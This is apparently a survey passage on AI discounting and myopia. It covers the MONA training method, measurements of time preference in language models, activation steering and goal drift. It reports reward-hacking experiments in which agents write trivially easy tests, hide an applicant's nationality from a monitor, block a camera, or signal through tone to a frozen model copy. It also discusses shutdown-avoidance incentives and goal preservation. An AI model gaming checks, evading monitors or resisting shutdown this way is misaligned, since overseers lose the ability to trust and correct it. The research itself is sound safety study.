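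An older idea is to make the agent myopic and let people do the looking ahead. Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents in 2014, which choose the actions an overseer would approve of. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises:

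immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later on. Later events don't affect the training signal for the current action, so γ is 0. The agent can still learn long plans if the overseer recognises each step as useful.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward an early action because it sets up a later hack, even if no human understands the plan. Under MONA, the early action earns no reward for setting up the later hack. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not any later ones. The agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

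They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards:

| Environment | What the agent should do | Multi-step hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write good tests, then code that passes them | Write correct but very easy tests |
| Loan applications | Remove the applicant's nationality, then decide | Hide the nationality in the wording |
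| Boxes and a camera | Push one box into a hole | Block the camera and push in two |

The first two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the programming task, the ordinary agent learned to write easy tests and scored well on them, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.

In the loan task, the applicant's nationality predicted the right answer every time, while their cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten application. The ordinary agent never mentioned it but described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary agent's accuracy fell sharply. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using the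 nationality, and changing it made no difference. The monitor may not have caused the concealment, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the ordinary agent still hid it.

The camera task was a small grid in which the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent optimised. Each box added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so pushing in a second box increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. With accurate approval, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but a moderate horizon could still give good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

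Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, and the agent soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary. They generally prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing the result.

### What impatience costs

Agents trained with MONA miss out on strategies that people can't recognise as good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, because experts first took it for a mistake and only later saw that it was brilliant. Because of such losses, they don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could usually detect and fix. They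 developed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

MONA also doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests. Each step must be small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. The experiments didn't include a shutdown button. In principle, a MONA agent has no reason to protect its future rewards, but an overseer who approved of it staying on to finish a job would be rewarding it for doing so.

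Training may also fail to produce the intended myopia, as it did with the agents that learned to cooperate despite γ = 0. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a model trained myopically could still learn to plan ahead internally. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the training incentive for multi-step hacks, and that a model could pursue them for other reasons.

An agent that really is impatient has other faults, such as neglecting delayed harm. The impatience that makes it unwilling to give up reward now for its own survival also makes it unwilling to do so for anyone else's. At γ = 0.9, a harm of 1,000 units due in 100 steps has a weight of only 0.027, so a gain of 0.03 now would outweigh it. At γ = 0.99, the same harm has a weight of 366.

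Impatience can also make an agent act rashly. Suppose an agent with harmful aims has a 10 per cent chance of seizing some resource now, or a 90 per cent chance if it cooperates for 100 steps first. It waits if γ is above about 0.978 and tries immediately if γ is lower. People would probably prefer the early attempt, since it usually fails and gives them a warning, but the warning is of little use if the failed attempt also does damage. Thornley expects an agent with no patience at all to look to us as though it were "flailing wildly", because it would ignore everything beyond its next action.

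Lowering γ can make an agent much less useful. By the earlier bound, an agent with γ = 0.9 can lose 87 per cent of the maximum value if the correct factor is 0.99. The lower γ also weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't remove it. The agent in the table would give up a reward of 99 to avoid an immediate shutdown at γ = 0.99, and would still give up 9 at γ = 0.9. An impatient agent has less reason to resist correction, as in the self-modification model, but it also gives less weight to what its successors do. If an impatient agent is safe but much less useful, developers may build a patient one instead.

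Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to keep agents patient while removing only their preference for longer runs. According to Thorstad, they trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button changed how long the run lasted. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever length of run they got, and to choose between the lengths almost at random. Such an agent can plan patiently within a run but won't give up anything to extend it.

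Choosing at random how long to run also reduces what an agent achieves. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent that always extends the game collects 100. Thorstad objects that a longer run is often worth having because the agent can do more good in it. The loss grows with the value of the extra time, so it is largest in the long projects for which designers want patient agents.

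## Time preferences measured in language models

Designers who want a patient agent first have to find out how patient it is. If the agent plans with an explicit discount factor γ, they can read the value in its code. A language model has no such value, and the discount factor in its training algorithm does little to predict its later choices. Researchers therefore measure a model's time preference the way economists measure a person's, by offering it a choice between money now and more money later.

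### From choices to a curve

Suppose a model chooses $1,000 now over $1,100 in a year, but waits if the later sum is $1,400. Researchers can try sums in between to find the indifference point, where the model picks each option half the time. If that point is $1,250, a dollar in a year has a weight of 1,000/1,250, or 0.8. Repeating this for other delays gives a discount curve.

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting are easier to tell apart at long delays. Suppose two agents both give a reward one year away a weight of 0.8. The exponential discounter gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and needs about $3,050 then to give up $1,000 now. The hyperbolic discounter gives it a weight of 0.44 and needs only $2,250.

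The weight that a person or model gives to later money may have little to do with how they value time. If a bank pays 5 per cent, even a very patient person should take $1,000 now over $1,030 in a year, because the bank would turn the $1,000 into $1,050. A language model can apply the same reasoning without having any time preference. Its training text also describes how people answer such questions, so it may be imitating them.

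A model can't spend money, so it may base its answer on what it infers the user wants. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) prints the reasoning of a model that had to choose between $20 and $30, with no delay for either amount. The model wrote that it couldn't receive money, wavered over answering "Indifferent", guessed at what the user expected, and chose the $30.

Instructions can change the answers too. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a few cents soon and 20 cents later, and asked at which choice the models would start to wait. They told the models to be future-oriented in some runs and present-oriented in others. The implied discount factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33.

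Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that shift. GPT-4o instead discounted more when told to be future-oriented. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also chose to wait longer in the role of a finance minister and to take money sooner in an imagined disaster. For models like these, an answer given without instructions may only reflect the role they adopt by default.

### A hyperbolic curve in GPT-4o

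Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the model's choices to find the later sum it valued as much as $1,000 now. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic function to the resulting discount weights. The hyperbolic function fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while the exponential one fitted poorly. Across the models they analysed, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the exponential fit got worse.

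Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a discount curve alone isn't enough to establish that. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 1.6 per cent, while an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.99 per month gives it 55 per cent. The trend with scale covers only models whose answers formed a consistent curve, because the researchers left out the rest.

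The curve also doesn't show that GPT-4o would abandon a plan, because the researchers, like the experimenters Halevy discusses, didn't offer the same payments again at a later date.

### Implied interest rates

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. The models chose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the runs, then found the annual interest rate that best matched all of a model's choices.

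The discount rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These correspond to yearly discount factors of about 0.96 and 0.9, or half-lives of about 18 and 6 years. Newer models' choices tended to fit a single rate more closely. In a further test of six models, giving the user any of 36 names hardly changed the rates.

Fish and colleagues also worked out a separate rate for each delay. An exponential discounter would have the same rate in every column:

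| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus discount almost exponentially, and o4-mini is slightly more impatient about long delays than short ones. This counts against a general trend towards hyperbolic discounting in more capable models, although the two studies used different sums of money and different prompts.

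GPT-4o's rates don't fit a simple hyperbola here either. A hyperbola that matched its 12.7 per cent at one month would still give 12.4 per cent at six months and 9.9 per cent at five years. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may instead be allowing for a cost of waiting at all. A constant rate of 5.8 per cent plus a flat cost of 60 cents would give 12.9, 7.0, 6.4 and 5.9 per cent, which is much closer. (This calculation isn't in the paper.)

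Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, and wrote that for most users, the trouble of waiting and keeping track of the payment would outweigh the extra $5. That is a judgement about the user's convenience, not a sign of the model's own impatience.

Fish and colleagues also told 15 of the models which annual rate the user wanted, from 1 to 20 per cent, and offered sums close to the break-even point. The models chose correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 98 per cent, even though its choices had shifted in the wrong direction when Mazyaki and colleagues told it to be future-oriented. Fish and colleagues gave it a specific rate and let it explain its reasoning, while Mazyaki and colleagues gave it a general instruction and allowed only a number in reply. Designers who know γ* should therefore probably state it as a rate instead of asking for patience.

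### Models without orderly discounting

Tak and colleagues found that time preferences were much less orderly in open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. They offered the models sums of up to $85 at delays of up to six months, and estimated how a model's chance of waiting depended on the delay and on the premium, the percentage by which the later sum exceeded the earlier one.

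If a model discounts the future, the premium required for it to choose a later reward should rise with the wait. Most of the models showed no such pattern, and for Qwen3-4B the required premium fell as the wait grew when the model reasoned before answering. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose required premium rose with the wait both with and without reasoning, though it discounted only weakly over short delays. Reasoning changed the premiums, so even Qwen3-8B had no single discount curve.

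This doesn't contradict EconEvals, which tested mostly larger commercial models, but it does mean that a fitted rate alone doesn't show that a language model has a discount rate. EconEvals therefore also reports how well the best-fitting rate matches the model's choices. These reliability scores ranged from 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.98 for GPT-5.

### More patient than people?

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave four models a standard 27-choice questionnaire that psychologists had used to compare heroin users with other people. The answers yield a value of k for the hyperbolic discount rule 1/(1+kt), where t is the delay in days.

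| Who answered | k | Delay at which a reward loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Heroin users | 0.025 | 40 days |
| Comparison group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |

The models' discount rates are five to eight times lower than the comparison group's. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a range of three to eight times, which also includes Qwen3-4B's rate when it answered as a heroin user (k = 0.0041).

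Even these low rates are higher than those in EconEvals. With k = 0.0016, a model would require about $104.80 in a month in place of $100 now. The most impatient model at that delay in EconEvals, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, required only about $102. The model versions may differ, but the gap suggests that how the question is asked has a large effect on the measured rate. The questionnaire is also coarse, since three of the four models received the same estimate.

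Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried a finer method on the two Qwen models, adjusting the later sum until the answer changed. The median k for Qwen3-4B rose from 0.0025 to 0.018, above that of the human comparison group, and its estimates for single questions reached 0.66. When the model reasoned in writing first, the researchers found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions. On one of the other 17, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week.

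The written reasoning didn't always explain the choice. Playing a heroin user, Qwen3-4B took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose the later sum when it was $925. It gave nearly the same reasons both times, all in favour of taking the $47. The finding that models are more patient than people therefore depends on the questionnaire, at least for Qwen3-4B.

### Rewards that arrive after the deadline

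The same researchers gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also set a deadline. If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, and the researchers call a model coherent if it chooses that option. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option:

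| Deadline | Can the ten-year option arrive in time? | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | No | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | No | 50% | 82% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 years | No | 53% | 92% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 years | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | Yes | 100% | 100% | 82% | 97% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the study's main model, looks undecided at the shorter deadlines because it mostly picked whichever option came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same option again in at most 6 per cent of cases. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, were 95 to 100 per cent coherent.

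Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models pass the test by following a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", instead of working out what can arrive in time. They cite the smaller Claude models, whose answers depend on option order when the deadline is 20 or 50 years away. But the correct answer also changes at exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned perfectly would switch its answer at the same point. Claude Opus 4.7 also remained stable at the long deadlines. Moving the larger payment to eight or twelve years would distinguish the two explanations, because a ten-year rule would then give wrong answers.

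This test measures whether a model takes account of a deadline, and has little to do with patience. A reward that can't arrive in time is worth nothing at any discount factor γ, so a model could be fully coherent on this test and still have the wrong γ.

The prompts without a deadline are a better measure of patience. Waiting for the $100,000 is the better choice at any constant annual discount rate below about 18 per cent, and Qwen3-4B waited 97 per cent of the time. Its questionnaire result (k = 0.0025) predicts that it would take the $20,000, which at that value of k is worth about $13,700 now, compared with about $9,900 for the $100,000. The questionnaire therefore failed to predict the model's choice, even though both were about money.

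### Steering the preference from inside

Researchers can also try to change a model's time preference directly. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that affect its choices between short-term and long-term options. In one method, they copied activations from a run with one time horizon into a run with another to see whether the answer changed. Most of the evidence pointed to layers 17 to 35.

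They then took a direction in the activations that separates short-term from long-term answers, and added a multiple of it while the model was running. At layer 22, a strong push towards the long term raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold. Pushing the other way made short-term answers more likely. In free text, the push shifted the model between dealing with urgent problems and planning strategically. Pushing only slightly harder made the writing worse, so the usable range is limited.

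A simple classifier detected the preference most accurately at layer 26, where it was 99 per cent accurate, but that layer was not a good place to change the preference. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. Someone who monitors a model's time preference at one layer may therefore need to intervene at another. The same region also carries information about whether earlier steps of a calculation contained errors, so it isn't devoted solely to time.

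Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the steering evidence suggestive. It comes from a single small model, and steering makes long-term answers more likely without setting the discount factor γ to a chosen value. If the long-term reward can't arrive before the deadline, steering towards it makes the choice worse.

### From stated preferences to long tasks

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models act on the preferences they state. They estimated how much a model valued each outcome in a set, then asked it open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that stated preferences carry over to other kinds of answer, but each test was a single reply that had no consequences for the model.

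The rates in EconEvals are also far too low to matter in most of agents' work. At 11.4 per cent a year, an hour's delay reduces a reward's weight by about 0.001 per cent. A discount rate that low can't explain why a coding agent would skip its tests to finish an hour sooner. The agent might have learned the habit in training, or it might not expect the tests to find anything.

EconEvals allows a rough comparison between stated patience and behaviour over many steps. In one of its tasks, an agent has 100 attempts to find the best way to spend a budget on products of unknown quality. A patient agent should be more willing to try new plans, because a poor result now may lead to better ones later. Among four reasoning models, o4-mini had the lowest implied interest rate, 3.9 per cent, making it the most patient by this measure, but tried the fewest new plans in the medium and hard versions of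 the task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest rate, 11.3 per cent, and tried more new plans than o4-mini.

Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and these four differ in general ability as well as in patience. In a separate test, telling Gemini 1.5 Pro that it had 100 attempts did not consistently make it explore more, so underestimating the task's length doesn't seem to explain its limited exploration. Fish and colleagues consider it an open question whether the interest rates apply in other settings, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave tasks with many turns to later work.

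### Goal drift in language-model agents

Other researchers have measured goal drift in such tasks directly. The *Technical Report* (2025) on the subject defines it as an agent's tendency to depart from a neutral baseline when it meets competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to its main one. All the agents tested drifted more when they had to adapt over long periods and the researchers pressured them to abandon their goal.

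Further experiments in the report suggest that pattern-matching is one cause. A language model works from its context, the text of the task so far, including its own earlier actions. As the context gets longer, the agents become more likely to continue the patterns in it. An agent that has spent a long time on a temporary goal may keep pursuing it because its context contains many earlier actions toward that goal.

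*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studies more recent models in a simulated stock market, where their goal is to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. They mostly kept to the goal under pressure. But when the researchers had them continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its drift without correcting it. This resembles the self-modifying system that passed on its instruction to skip certificate checks, except that here the error passes through a record of past behaviour instead of a rewritten program.

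Discounting is not among these causes. Competing goals, pressure and misleading records could all make an agent drift even if it gave every step equal weight. The inherited drift is especially hard to attribute to time preference, because the same model behaves differently when only its starting record changes. To test for discounting, researchers would have to keep the record the same and vary how soon a tempting reward was due. An agent with hyperbolic preferences should abandon its goal more often as the reward gets closer.

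Models' stated attitudes to their own goals are not enough to predict how stable those goals will be. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which one of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to these reversals, especially when the preference was strong. This looks like the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. An agent could also dislike changing its goals and still drift from them if it didn't recognise that the record in front of it had led it away.

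Drift that comes from the context leaves the model unchanged. Operators can check for it by giving a fresh copy the original instructions and the same facts about the situation, but no record of earlier actions. If the fresh copy pursues the original goal, a restart should remove the drift, though it may come back if the new run includes the agent's old notes or action log.
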